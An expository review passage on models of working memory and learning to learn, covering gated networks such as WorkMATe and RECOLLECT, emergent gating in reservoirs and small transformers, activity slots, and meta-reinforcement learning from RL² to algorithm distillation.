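Feedback from the chosen action could provide the neuron-specific part. In AuGMEnT, a 2015 model by Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema, the output unit for the chosen action sends a signal back to the units that drove it. Each synapse forms a tag in proportion to this feedback and to its own contribution, and a broadcast prediction error then changes the tagged synapses. The feedback connections learn by the same rule as the forward ones, so their strengths become proportional, which eases the weight transport problem. But AuGMEnT stores all its input and has no way to discard it, so the modeller has to clear its memory after every trial.

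Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues (2021) added gates in *Flexible Working Memory Through Selective Gating and Attentional Tagging*. Their model, WorkMATe, has two memory blocks. At each step it chooses a movement and one of three gating actions: store the current stimulus in block 1, store it in block 2, or ignore it. Each action has an estimated value, and the prediction error uses the sum of the two chosen values. Only movements earn reward, so the network has to learn which gating actions help.

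WorkMATe largely avoids the problem of credit through time because reward only has to train the decision to store a stimulus, not the stored pattern. The stimulus enters a block through fixed random connections and stays unchanged until another replaces it. The tags keep 72 per cent of their strength at each step, so about 4 per cent is left after ten steps, but credit can still reach earlier decisions through the values of the states in between.

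All 500 WorkMATe networks learned a version of the 1-2-AX task in which the sequences grew longer as performance improved. The median network needed about 62,000 trials, 42,000 of them at the hardest level. One network that Kruijne and colleagues examined kept the digit in one memory block and the latest symbol in the other. PBWM had to be given the correct answer to learn its responses, whereas WorkMATe learned both its gates and its responses from reward. In 2009 Todd, Niv and Cohen had already shown that reward alone could train a version of PBWM reduced to a table of all possible situations. WorkMATe learned the easiest level more slowly than this tabular version because it first had to learn to tell overlapping stimuli apart, but after that it learned about as fast.

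The policy also carried over to new stimuli. In a task that required judging whether two patterns matched, the median network needed about 12,700 trials to learn with the first set of patterns, 1,066 with the second and 344 with the sixth. A built-in circuit that compares the current stimulus with each block made this easier.

Extra blocks did not harm WorkMATe's learning, unlike the extra stripes in Soni and Frank's networks. Networks with two, three or four blocks all learned the matching task in about 12,500 trials, and those with a single block took twice as long. One probable reason is that WorkMATe selects one gating action at a time, so each extra block adds one option instead of doubling the number of combinations. But Kruijne and colleagues tested at most four blocks, on a task that requires storing only one item.

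WorkMATe has no operation that combines a new item with an old one, so keeping the running total of evidence that a bandit player needs would be awkward. None of its four tasks tests this.

### One gate, trained by dopamine and feedback

*Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* (van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte, 2024) presents a network called RECOLLECT. The network uses a dopamine-like signal to learn to control its memory, as in the gating account, and can then adapt with its weights fixed, as in meta-RL.

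Each memory unit has one gate:

Mⱼ(t) = kⱼ(t) · Mⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − kⱼ(t)) · Cⱼ(t)

The gate kⱼ and the candidate content Cⱼ both lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current input. A gate near 1 keeps the old content, and a gate near 0 replaces it. The output units estimate the value of each action from the memory, and the network usually takes the action with the highest value.

For a synapse from input i to the candidate content, learning uses

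e(t) = kⱼ(t) · e(t − 1) + (1 − kⱼ(t)) · xᵢ(t) · s

T(t) = λγ · T(t − 1) + e(t) · Bⱼ

ΔW = β · δ(t) · T(t)

where e is the trace, s is the slope of the candidate unit's response, T is the tag, Bⱼ is the feedback from the chosen action to memory unit j, λ and γ set how fast the tag fades, and β is the learning rate. For a synapse onto the gate, the last term of the trace becomes (Mⱼ(t − 1) − Cⱼ(t)) · xᵢ(t) · s. This makes sense because the gate's setting matters only when the old content differs from the new.

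The trace fades at the same rate as the memory it tracks. Suppose s is 1 and an input of 1 arrives when the gate is at 0.2. The trace becomes 0.8. If the gate then stays at 0.95 for five steps, the trace falls to 0.62. If a signal at the end of the trial drops the gate to 0.1, both the memory and the trace of that input almost vanish.

With these equations, the traces and feedback give the same gradients as backpropagation through time, without a backward pass. Van den Berg and colleagues achieved this by removing the connections from memory units to one another and to the gates, so each synapse can affect later activity by only one route. These connections make credit hard to assign in an ordinary recurrent network, and with them in place the rule is only an approximation. In the bandit tasks, the network still has some recurrence through its behaviour, because it receives its last action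 as input.

Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that each memory unit might stand for a loop through the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, including the direct and indirect pathways, though they say the exact mapping remains to be worked out. The gate is a graded multiplier with its own unit, as in an LSTM. The network does not choose it as an action or use an address to locate items.

### How long RECOLLECT takes to learn

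In the saccade task, the colour of a central marker indicates whether to look towards a remembered cue or away from it. Each network received a reward of 0.2 for looking at the marker and 1.5 for a correct eye movement after the delay. All 20 networks, each with seven memory units, learned the task. The figures below come from two studies with somewhat different set-ups, so the comparison is only rough.

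| Network | What it must learn about its memory | Median trials |
|---|---|---|
| AuGMEnT | Nothing: it stores everything, and the modeller clears it | 4,100 |
| WorkMATe with preset gates | Nothing | about 5,000 |
| WorkMATe | What to store, and in which block | about 15,000 |
| RECOLLECT with an end-of-trial signal | When to keep and when to forget | 24,657 |
| RECOLLECT without that signal | The same, and where trials end | 73,614 |

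Control over memory is difficult to learn even when the task barely requires it. After training, some of RECOLLECT's memory units stayed active through the delay, for longer when the delay was longer, much like neurons in the monkey parietal cortex.

To test learning to learn, van den Berg and colleagues used two levers that gave rewards with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Each network had only four or five memory units and trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls. The researchers then froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes. In one version the levers swapped probabilities after every episode, and the median network chose the better lever on 99.7 per cent of pulls. This version is weak evidence of learning from reward, because a signal marked the end of each episode and the network could change levers when it appeared. Without the signal, the median number of wrong pulls rose from 99 to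 3,661, or from about 0.3 to about 12 per cent of 30,000 pulls. Van den Berg and colleagues report 300,000 pulls, but 300 episodes of 100 make 30,000, which also fits the 99.7 per cent.

In the other version, the better lever was picked at random after each episode, so the network had to find it from its rewards. The median network chose the better lever on 94.9 per cent of pulls. A perfect player, who starts each episode with a guess and then follows the evidence, would average 98 per cent. RECOLLECT had thus learned a good though imperfect procedure for finding the better lever, which it could use with its weights frozen.

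Van den Berg and colleagues describe this performance as only slightly below that of the LSTM networks Wang and colleagues trained in 2016, with 97.2 per cent of pulls correct against 98.5. But the 97.2 per cent comes from an example network that did better than the median, and 98.5 is more than a perfect player would average. If each wrong pull adds 0.5 to the regret, as in the 2016 study, the regret of 1.1 they cite for the LSTM networks corresponds to 97.8 per cent correct. A typical RECOLLECT network therefore made about twice as many errors as the LSTM networks, which is still respectable for a network with five memory units and a local learning rule.

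RECOLLECT compares less favourably with animals. In an experiment by Brunswik, rats in a two-armed maze adjusted faster to each successive reversal, and improved within eight episodes. RECOLLECT's pattern was similar, but van den Berg and colleagues had to plot its 175th to 226th episodes to show it. They attribute the difference to their networks starting with no experience, and Soni and Frank give the same explanation for their own networks.

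### What the objection defeats

A single number broadcast to every synapse seems inadequate for training a large recurrent network if nothing else distinguishes the synapses. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) reports that such a signal rewards a synapse that contributed almost nothing as much as one that produced the right movement. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a model whose designers replaced a single prediction error, broadcast to every synapse, with a second pass through the network. These are engineering decisions, not evidence about brains, but they are consistent with the concern about assigning credit to individual synapses.

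Adding a signal specific to each neuron helps, and it may not have to be precise. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) uses random feedback in place of exact return connections. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* adapts this model and assigns its recurrent part to the association and prefrontal cortex, its value estimate to the striatum and its prediction error to dopamine neurons. The model learns while the task is running, whereas the original model of this type relied on backpropagation through time. It is closer than RECOLLECT to the circuit that Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose, because its recurrent units affect one another. But it learns to predict reward and does not choose actions, so it is not yet evidence that dopamine can produce a fast learning algorithm.

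Recurrent networks have also learned to act under a local learning rule. In *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, they learned from reward alone to perform visual searches and other operations in sequence, though within single trials and not across a family of tasks.

Alternatively, dopamine may not need to train the recurrent connections at all. *Joint encoding of "what" and "when" predictions through error-modulated plasticity* (2025) leaves them fixed and trains only the connections that read out the activity. A random network already retains traces of recent rewards, so a striatum trained by dopamine might learn to use them. But Hattori and colleagues slowed learning in mice by blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which suggests that cortical connections do change usefully. Training the cortex by prediction, as Blanco-Pozo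 and colleagues propose, would change the teaching signal but not solve the credit problem, because a connection may still affect a prediction many steps later.

The present simulations are therefore not evidence that dopamine alone could train the network. The objection does not refute the meta-RL account, whose central claim is about what slow training by reward produces, but the account does need a second signal. Dopamine can signal whether an outcome was better than expected, but another signal has to indicate which synapses were responsible. RECOLLECT shows that such a pair of signals can produce learning to learn in one simple kind of task. Nobody has yet shown this for the two-step task or Harlow's task in a network whose units are connected to one another, and a failure there would damage the account much more than the implausibility of backpropagation does.

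The amendment can also be tested in animals. If feedback from the chosen action assigns the credit, blocking that feedback to the prefrontal cortex after each choice should slow a mouse's training even while its dopamine neurons respond normally. The same block should have little effect on a mouse that already knows the task, unless the cortex also needs the feedback to remember what the mouse just chose.

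## Gates that appear in networks built without them

PBWM, WorkMATe and RECOLLECT are built with gates, and training only teaches the gates when to open. If working memory needs gating as much as gating theorists believe, training might also produce something like it in networks built without gates. Researchers have looked for this in recurrent networks and small transformers.

### A random network that stores a number on command

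Strock, Hinaut and Rougier (2019), in *A Robust Model of Gated Working Memory*, gave a network a new number V between −1 and 1 at every step, along with a trigger T that was usually 0 and occasionally 1. The network had to output the number that had come with the latest trigger:

M(t) = T(t) · V(t) + (1 − T(t)) · M(t − 1)

This is the equation for a PBWM stripe, with the trigger in place of the gate.

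The network was a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, and had 1,000 ordinary tanh units. Strock and colleagues trained only the connections from these units to the output, using linear regression on 25,000 steps with the correct answers supplied. Random connections also fed the output back into the reservoir. In a 2,500-step test, the output stayed within 0.01 of the correct value, and the typical error was about 0.003. Training on as few as four different numbers was enough for the network to hold the numbers in between.

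V kept changing while the network held an earlier value, and nothing blocked it. Two extra streams of irrelevant numbers did not increase the error either. The typical error rose to about 0.02 when the network had to hold three numbers at once, each with its own trigger.

### Line attractors

A network that stores one of a few items can have a separate attractor for each. To store any number in a range, it needs a continuous row of resting states, which is called a line attractor. Two units are enough to show how one works:

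h₁(t + 1) = 0.5h₁(t) + 0.5h₂(t)

h₂(t + 1) = 0.5h₁(t) + 0.5h₂(t)

Any state in which the two units are equal stays the same, so (0.4, 0.4) stores 0.4 and (0.7, 0.7) stores 0.7. If noise pushes (0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.3), the next step restores it. If noise pushes it to (0.6, 0.4), the next step gives (0.5, 0.5), and the stored value has changed permanently. A line attractor therefore corrects noise that pushes the state off the line, but not noise that moves it along the line. It also needs precise weights. With weights of 0.49 instead of 0.5, only 36 per cent of the stored value would be left after 50 steps.

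The single unit that added up evidence in the two-armed bandit was also a line attractor, because its recurrent weight was exactly 1. The same mechanism can therefore support both the fast learning in the meta-RL account and the storage of an item.

Strock and colleagues started their trained network from values between −5 and 5 and ran it without input. Values between −1 and 1 barely changed, while those outside that range drifted to its nearer end. The network had formed a line segment of nearly stable states that covered only the values used in the task.

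### A gate made from three ordinary units

A line attractor explains how the network holds a number but not how it replaces one. To explain the replacement, Strock and colleagues built a network of three units by hand:

X₁ = tanh(bV)

X₂ = tanh(bV + aT)

X₃ = tanh(bM + aT)

new M = (X₁ − X₂ + X₃) / b

Suppose a is 10, b is 0.001, and the network holds M = −0.2 when V = 0.6 arrives. Without a trigger, X₁ and X₂ are both 0.0006 and cancel. X₃ is −0.0002, so M stays at −0.2. A trigger pushes X₂ and X₃ to the flat top of the tanh curve, where both are almost exactly 1, so they cancel instead. Only X₁ is left, and M becomes 0.6.

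When b is small, the three equations reduce to

new M = (1 − g) · M + g · V, with g = tanh²(aT)

The factor g behaves like a gate, although no unit in the network is a gate. It can also be partly open, as when aT is 1 and g is 0.58. The memory decays slowly because the tanh curve bends slightly even near 0. With b at 0.001, a stored 0.5 would take about a million steps to fall to 0.46.

Strock and colleagues then sorted the units of the trained reservoir by the strength of their connections from V and T. They found that regression had formed a gate from the randomly connected units, with three groups whose combined contributions to the output matched those of X₁, X₂ and X₃ with correlations above 0.999.

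The result calls for caution when looking for gates in neural recordings. Many units in the reservoir kept following V while the gate was closed, so a prefrontal neuron's response to an irrelevant stimulus does not show that the stimulus has entered memory. Steady firing is also an unreliable sign of memory. In a version of the task where the network read its numbers from images of digits, the output held a constant level even though hardly any unit did.

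However, the trigger signaled when to store a number, so the network did not have to learn this, as PBWM does. Strock and colleagues suggest that the reservoir could stand for the cortex and the trained output for the striatum, with dopamine training the connections between them. But their own training methods used the correct output, not reward. Their mapping also makes the striatum necessary for maintaining the stored number, because the number survives only if the output feeds back into the reservoir. Silencing the striatum during the delay should therefore erase the number, whereas in PBWM the item would survive.

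### The reference-back task as text

A transformer is a harder place to look for gates because it does not have to hold items in memory, since its attention mechanism can look back at every earlier item in the input. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, reasoned that if capacity limits come from the difficulty of managing memory rather than a shortage of space, a transformer should have the same difficulty. Their paper extends the 2024 study of the same name by Traylor and colleagues.

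Both versions are text forms of the reference-back-2 task, which Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank gave to people. Each trial has an instruction (store or ignore), the name of one of two registers, and a symbol. The network must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. In the sequence below, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3. The first four trials follow an example from the 2024 paper, and the last two extend it.

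| Trial | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | 5 | different | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | store | 1 | 3 | same | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | ignore | 1 | 4 | different | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | ignore | 0 | 5 | same | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | store | 0 | 3 | different | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | ignore | 0 | 5 | different | 3 | 3 |

A network that ignored the registers would get trial 5 wrong, since symbol 3 is in memory but in the wrong register. Trial 6 would catch a network that checked only whether register 0 had ever stored a 5. That shortcut gives the right answer on about 80 per cent of trials, while always answering "different" is right on about 66 per cent.

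Soni and colleagues used the smallest transformer they could make that still learned the task. It had two layers, each with two attention heads, and none of the other processing stages that language models have between attention layers. They trained it for 60 passes through 100,000 sequences of ten trials, giving it the correct answer after every trial.

### Keys and queries as gates

Attention weights each earlier trial by how well its key matches the current query. A made-up scoring rule shows how this could solve the task. Suppose that on trial 6 the network gives each earlier trial j the score 30m + 2j, where m is 1 if that trial stored a symbol in the register now being tested and 0 otherwise. Trials 1 and 5 stored symbols in that register, register 0, so they score 32 and 40, while trials 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 6 and 8. Softmax converts these scores into weights and gives trial 5 a weight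 of 99.97 per cent, so the network reads symbol 3 and answers "different".

The trained network did something similar, though less sharply. Its first layer combined each trial's instruction, register and symbol into one vector. In the second layer, about 70 per cent of the attention went to the trial that had last stored a symbol in the relevant register, and only 0.4 per cent went to trials marked "ignore".

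Attention weights alone do not prove that a network relies on what it attends to. Both papers therefore use path patching, which changes one route through a network and leaves the rest alone:

1. Run the network on a normal sequence, such as trials 1 to 4 above. The answer on trial 4 is "same".
2. Run it on a copy with one word changed, for example with "ignore" in place of "store" on trial 1. Register 0 would then still hold symbol 4, so the correct answer on trial 4 would be "different".
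3. Return to the normal sequence, but replace the keys that the second layer uses for trial 1 with those from the altered copy. Everything else keeps its normal value.
4. See whether the answer changes to "different".

In the most closely examined network, the answer changed every time. The keys of a trial thus determine whether the network can retrieve that trial's symbol later, so they act as an input gate. Changing the register in the keys moved the symbol to the other address, also every time.

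The register named in the query determined which trial the network attended to. When the researchers changed only the query on trial 4, so that it referred to register 1, attention moved from trial 1 to trial 2 and the answer changed accordingly. Changing the symbol or the instruction in the query did not affect where the network attended. The network found the right register first and compared symbols afterwards, as an output gate would require.

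The transformer still differs from a gate in the brain in an important way. An ignored symbol never enters a PBWM stripe, and a replaced one is no longer stored. In the transformer, both remain in the text, and the network passes over them only because of their keys or their age. If the task changed and required the ignored symbol on trial 3, a transformer could learn to retrieve it, but a PBWM network would have nothing to retrieve.

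### When gating did not develop

The 2024 paper was limited to this mechanism and a comparison of 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. It left generalization, extra registers and separate sets of symbols for later work, and the 2026 version covers all three. The separate sets matter most, because a reader might otherwise suspect that attention always looks like gating.

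Soni and colleagues trained networks on two easier versions of the task. In both, each register had its own set of symbols, so the symbol alone identified the register. In the "ignore-integrated" version, the ignored symbols came from the same two sets, so the network still had to use the instruction. In the "ignore-separated" version, they came from a separate set, so the network could learn to disregard them regardless of the instruction.

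Under path patching, the ignore-separated networks showed neither input nor output gating, while the ignore-integrated networks showed input gating but no output gating. The networks acquired only the gates their task required, which is good evidence that attention alone does not amount to gating.

The test measures output gating by changing the register name in the query, so it would miss a network that read its memory selectively but worked out the register from the symbol. The ignore-integrated networks may therefore have selected by content instead of by role. The test is still the right comparison for the gating account, because proponents claim that gating's special advantage is that an address does not depend on the item.

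### New pairings

To find out whether the networks' role addresses worked for new pairings of symbol and register, Soni and colleagues withheld some pairings from training. They then mixed familiar and new pairings in the same test:

| Training | Correct on familiar pairings | Correct on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols, 5 per cent withheld from one register | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Shared symbols, 60 per cent withheld from one register | 99.3% | 95.3% |
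| Separate symbols, ignore-integrated | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols, ignore-separated | 80.8% | 88.6% |

With 60 per cent of the symbols withheld, each register was still paired with 35 symbols in training, against 25 in the ignore-integrated version. The networks that had developed gates did much better on new pairings than those that had not. The low score of 77.2 per cent makes sense if the ignore-integrated networks used the symbol to find the register, because a symbol paired with a new register would send them to the wrong address. Oddly, the networks in the last row did better on new pairings than on familiar ones. Soni and colleagues take this as a sign of a brittle, memorized solution but do not work out the details.

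These figures do not isolate the benefit of gating, because the networks with gates also had more varied training. Their training data included many symbols in both registers, while the other networks were never trained on any symbol in more than one. A cleaner test would compare networks trained on the same data, only some of which developed gates. The 20 networks from the original comparison would be suitable, but neither paper tests them on new pairings.

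None of the networks was tested on a wholly new symbol, because every symbol withheld from one register had appeared in the other. The sentence networks of Kriete and colleagues had the same limitation.

### A third register

Soni and colleagues added a third register to test whether transformers also have trouble learning to manage more stores. Accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent, and training for twice as long did not help. Networks already trained on two registers passed 95 per cent within the first few rounds of training on three. Earlier training on separate symbols, which had not produced gates, helped much less. Each condition included 22 networks.

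Pretraining thus raised what Soni and colleagues call effective capacity, and the failure of longer training suggests that the gain came from more than extra practice. The result also gives some support to Soni and Frank's proposal that people bring a general gating policy to new memory tasks, though it comes from a different kind of network.

"Capacity limit" may be too strong a term for the result. Individual networks had scored between 94 and 100 per cent with two registers, so adding a third lowered accuracy by only a few points. A person with too many items to remember does far worse. The network also had only two attention heads in each layer, which may have been too few to handle three registers. Soni and colleagues did not report whether a larger transformer has the same difficulty.

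### Slots without stripes

Recurrent networks face a stricter version of the problem because they cannot directly access earlier inputs. *A tale of two algorithms* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on a wide range of sequence memory tasks learn to keep items in "activity slots". A slot is a direction in the activity of a whole population of neurons, so it does not need its own group of neurons.

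For example, four neurons can hold two slots if slot A is the pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and slot B is the pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Storing 3 in A and 2 in B means adding three times the first pattern to twice the second, which gives (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5). Multiplying this activity by pattern A, neuron by neuron, and summing the results returns 3, and doing the same with pattern B returns 2. If the content of B changes to −1, the activity becomes (1, 2, 1, 2), and reading A still gives 3. The network can therefore change one slot without disturbing the other, even though every neuron takes part in both.

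Whittington and colleagues also develop a theory that relates this kind of memory to the hippocampus's episodic memory, which records events. The two are mathematical counterparts, except that this kind stores a sequence in activity and episodic memory stores it in synapses. Activity slots therefore meet the meta-RL account's requirement that fast learning happen without synaptic change. According to Whittington and colleagues, the same slots explain recordings from the prefrontal cortex in tasks that range from learning lists to recalling an item from a cue.

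Xie and colleagues (2022) imaged thousands of prefrontal neurons in macaque monkeys that memorized a sequence of locations and reproduced it after a delay. Activity during the delay was a sum of separate components, one for each position in the sequence, and each component encoded the location at that position. The same code applied to new sequences. The components were spread over large, overlapping groups of neurons.

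The overlap is hard to reconcile with PBWM, in which one gate controls a whole stripe. If the four neurons above shared a gate, opening it to change B would overwrite A as well. A striatal signal could change one slot alone only by pushing the neurons in that slot's particular pattern, and the basal ganglia's gates seem too coarse to do this. Gating theorists could reply that separate stripes store different kinds of item, such as a place and a tone, while the positions in a single list share a stripe. The recordings do not rule this out, but PBWM would then need another mechanism for selecting within a stripe.

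### How often training produces gates

Separately trained networks do not all develop gates, so working memory tasks do not force every learner to discover them. Of the 20 transformers in the original comparison, five answered every test question correctly, and three of these passed both patching tests less than halfway through training. The other 15 scored at least 94 per cent on the task, but some scored as low as 49 per cent on the patching tests. These had found some other way of answering, which neither version of the paper identifies.

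Recurrent networks trained on the same task can also store memories in different ways. *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that standard networks trained on one sequence task fell into two types. One type developed slots like those in the monkey recordings and could handle sequences of new lengths. The other stored items in patterns that shifted over time and misordered them when the length changed. In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), networks trained on a single memory task with different settings held their memories in several ways, including steady states and repeating cycles.

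Gates and slots are therefore common but not inevitable solutions. Networks that have them seem to perform better outside their training conditions, so animals that face varied problems might be more likely to end up with them than a network trained on a single problem.

### Which account gains

Gating theorists can take these studies as support for their description of working memory. Networks with no striatum learned to select items on arrival, store them by role and select them again for use. They did so when the task required it and often did not otherwise, which suggests that PBWM describes something such tasks require as well as a feature of brain anatomy.

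But the same results weaken the case for gates in the striatum, since a general-purpose network can learn gating through training. Someone who favours meta-RL can accept the gating theorists' whole account of what gating does and still maintain that a recurrent prefrontal network learns to do it. Strock's network best supports this view because it consists of plain tanh units.

Transformers are weaker evidence that gating can emerge without being built in, because attention already multiplies stored items by learned weights and finds them by address. Soni and colleagues say that the architecture lends itself to role-addressable memory. Training taught the transformers a particular way to use these mechanisms, whereas a plain recurrent network would also have to develop the mechanisms themselves.

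These studies give neither side much evidence about learning from reward. The transformers received the correct answer on every trial, and backpropagation computed how each weight should change. Their input also specified when to store a symbol, as Strock's trigger did. A person doing the 1-2-AX task gets no such instruction and must learn from reward to remember the digits. RECOLLECT used reward and feedback to learn when to store, but its gate was built in. Hattori's networks of plain units come closest to learning a gate from reward, because they were trained on reward without instructions to store, although their task hardly required separate stores.

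The transformers also got far more practice than people need for the task, training on six million sequences, counting repeats. Soni and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that they used only one task.

The missing experiment would train plain recurrent units on the 1-2-AX task with reward alone and no instruction to store. Partway through a sequence, researchers could then alter only the activity that represents the digit. If the network stored the digit separately, changing the 1 to a 2 should make it treat B followed by Y as the target instead of A followed by X, while leaving its memory of the latest letter intact. If the change also disturbed the letter, the network would have solved the task without separate stores. Repeating this with many networks would show how often reward leads to gating in networks built without it, and whether the networks that develop it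 also learn new versions of the task faster.

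## Learning algorithms that arise inside trained agents

Soni and colleagues' transformers learned to manage a memory, but their task left them nothing to discover during a test. An agent with a learned inner algorithm could improve at an unfamiliar task by trying actions and using the results to make better choices, all with its weights fixed. The two accounts of prefrontal cortex imply different ways an artificial agent might acquire this ability.

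On the meta-RL account, a learning algorithm emerges without being designed in when an agent has a memory, receives its own actions and rewards as input, and trains on varied but related tasks. The gating account predicts more limited adaptation. Reward teaches the agent a policy over internal actions, such as storing an item or leaving a memory store unchanged, and the agent can adapt only as far as changing the contents of its memory can change its choices. WorkMATe, an artificial agent of this kind, has difficulty keeping a running total.

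### Two papers from November 2016

Two groups published the idea of meta-RL in recurrent networks in the same month. Wang and colleagues started from a method that Hochreiter and colleagues had described in 2001. In that method, a recurrent network worked through a series of functions, one per episode. At each step it received a number x and the correct y for the previous step, and had to output the y that matched the new x. After training on many functions from one family, it could fit a new one with its weights frozen. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answers with the network's last action and the reward that followed. This makes the problem harder because a reward shows only how well one action turned out, not which action would have been best, so the network has to learn to explore.

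*RL²* (Duan et al., 2016) trained a recurrent network on blocks of several episodes, drawing a new task for each block. The network's activity carried over between episodes and reset only when the task changed. Training maximised reward over the whole block, which makes early exploration worthwhile. In one task, the agent had to find a target in a maze from camera images, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.04 per step. An agent that took 100 steps in the first episode and, by remembering the route, 20 in the second would earn −3 and then 0.2. Without that memory, it would earn −3 both times.

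A single recurrent network does all of this, so the division into outer and inner loops is partly a way of describing it. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about RL².

Duan and colleagues compared their networks with human-designed methods for the same problems. The figures below are average total rewards. The last two rows come from randomly generated environments with ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes.

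| Problem | Random choice | Best designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random environment, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random environment, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The networks did best relative to other methods when they had little time to learn. Ten episodes are too few to estimate a random environment well, and Duan and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to settle early on whatever looked good. On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, they fell behind the Gittins index method, achieving about 88 per cent of its improvement over random choice.

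To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one it had learned from reward. Under the three conditions of the meta-RL account, a good inner algorithm is useful, but slow training may not produce one.

### Why training on many tasks favours Bayesian inference

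In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued that an agent that fully optimises its average performance over a family of tasks must behave as a Bayesian would, updating its beliefs about which task it faces.

Suppose each training episode uses one of two coins, with equal probability. One lands heads 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The network predicts each toss from the earlier ones and is not told which coin it has. In 3,200 episodes, each coin appears about 1,600 times. The first two tosses are heads in about 900 episodes with the first coin and about 100 with the second. The third toss is heads in about 675 of the 900 and 25 of the 100, or 700 of the 1,000. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. On these episodes, it is lowest if the network gives heads a probability of 0.7.

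Bayes' rule gives the same number. Two heads raise the belief in the first coin to 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Nobody had to program the rule or calculate a belief, because the frequencies in the training data already contain the answer for every possible opening. In general, the best prediction is

P(next | history) = Σ P(task | history) · P(next | history, task)

where the sum runs over all tasks in the training distribution.

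The same reasoning applies to actions. After a given history, the agent cannot tell which of several tasks it is in, so the best action is the one with the highest expected return over those tasks, weighted by their probabilities. Return includes later rewards, so an action can be worth taking for the information it gives. Suppose the left arm always gives a reward of 0.6, while the right arm gives 1 on every pull in half of the episodes and 0 on every pull in the rest. For a single pull, the left arm is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.5. If an episode has ten pulls, an agent that tries the right arm first and switches to the left if it gets 0 earns 10 in half of the episodes and 5.4 in the rest. Its average is 7.7, against 6 for always pulling left. Training on ten-pull episodes therefore favours weights that make the agent explore first.

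The argument applies to the best possible network. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives two conditions for a trained network to match it: the network must be able to represent the optimal predictor, and training must converge fully. In the 50-arm bandit, the network could copy the Gittins method, which met the first condition, but training did not fully converge.

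Both conditions seem to hold in the small tasks that Mikulik and colleagues studied. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on nearly the same behaviour as the optimal strategy. They mastered some parts of the episode before others. Although they had trained on episodes of 20 steps, in the published examples they stayed close to the optimum for 30.

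Translating the networks' activity into the optimal strategy's memory states was more accurate than translating in the opposite direction, probably because the strategy keeps a count, which does not record the order of the tosses. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the strategy in the same state but may leave a trained network in different ones. Training favours good predictions but does not penalise keeping unnecessary information. The algorithm a network learns can therefore be nearly optimal without matching the simpler textbook version.

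### How far the learned procedure carries

The Bayesian argument also helps to interpret puzzling results about transfer. Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits whose two payoff probabilities added to 1, with an easy version (0.1 and 0.9), a medium one (0.25 and 0.75) and a hard one (0.4 and 0.6). Networks trained on the easy or medium version did as well on the hard version as networks trained on it, or slightly better. Networks trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other two.

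In theory, transfer should work equally well in both directions, because the best choice is always the arm with more evidence behind it, however large the gap between the payoffs. The poor transfer from the hard version suggests that the networks learned this rule only roughly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be the cause. When payoffs are nearly equal, a better choice raises reward only slightly, so slow training gets a weak signal.

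An inner algorithm's attitude to risk also depends on what the outer loop optimises, and training for average reward makes it indifferent to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the expected return, so it would always take an even chance of 2.1 or nothing over a certain 1. It is also neutral to ambiguity, which means it acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. For example, it values a bet on a fair coin the same as a bet on a coin it knows nothing about. People tend to avoid ambiguous bets, which may be an advantage where mistakes are dangerous. The researchers changed the training procedure to make agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and confirmed the effect in simple decision experiments.

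### Copying a learning algorithm into a transformer

Reward trained the weights in both 2016 studies. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced an inner algorithm by imitation instead. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete learning history, from clumsy beginnings to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from what had come before it, by minimising

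L = −Σ log P(aₜ | o₁, a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where o is an observation, a an action and r a reward. The histories show a learner improving, so a network can predict later actions accurately only if it has learned how that learner changes in response to rewards. When it then acts in a new task and its own results become the history, it should improve in the same way.

The history has to span several episodes, because otherwise the network's input would not include any improvement from one episode to the next. Laskin and colleagues used segments of histories instead of whole histories because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the length.

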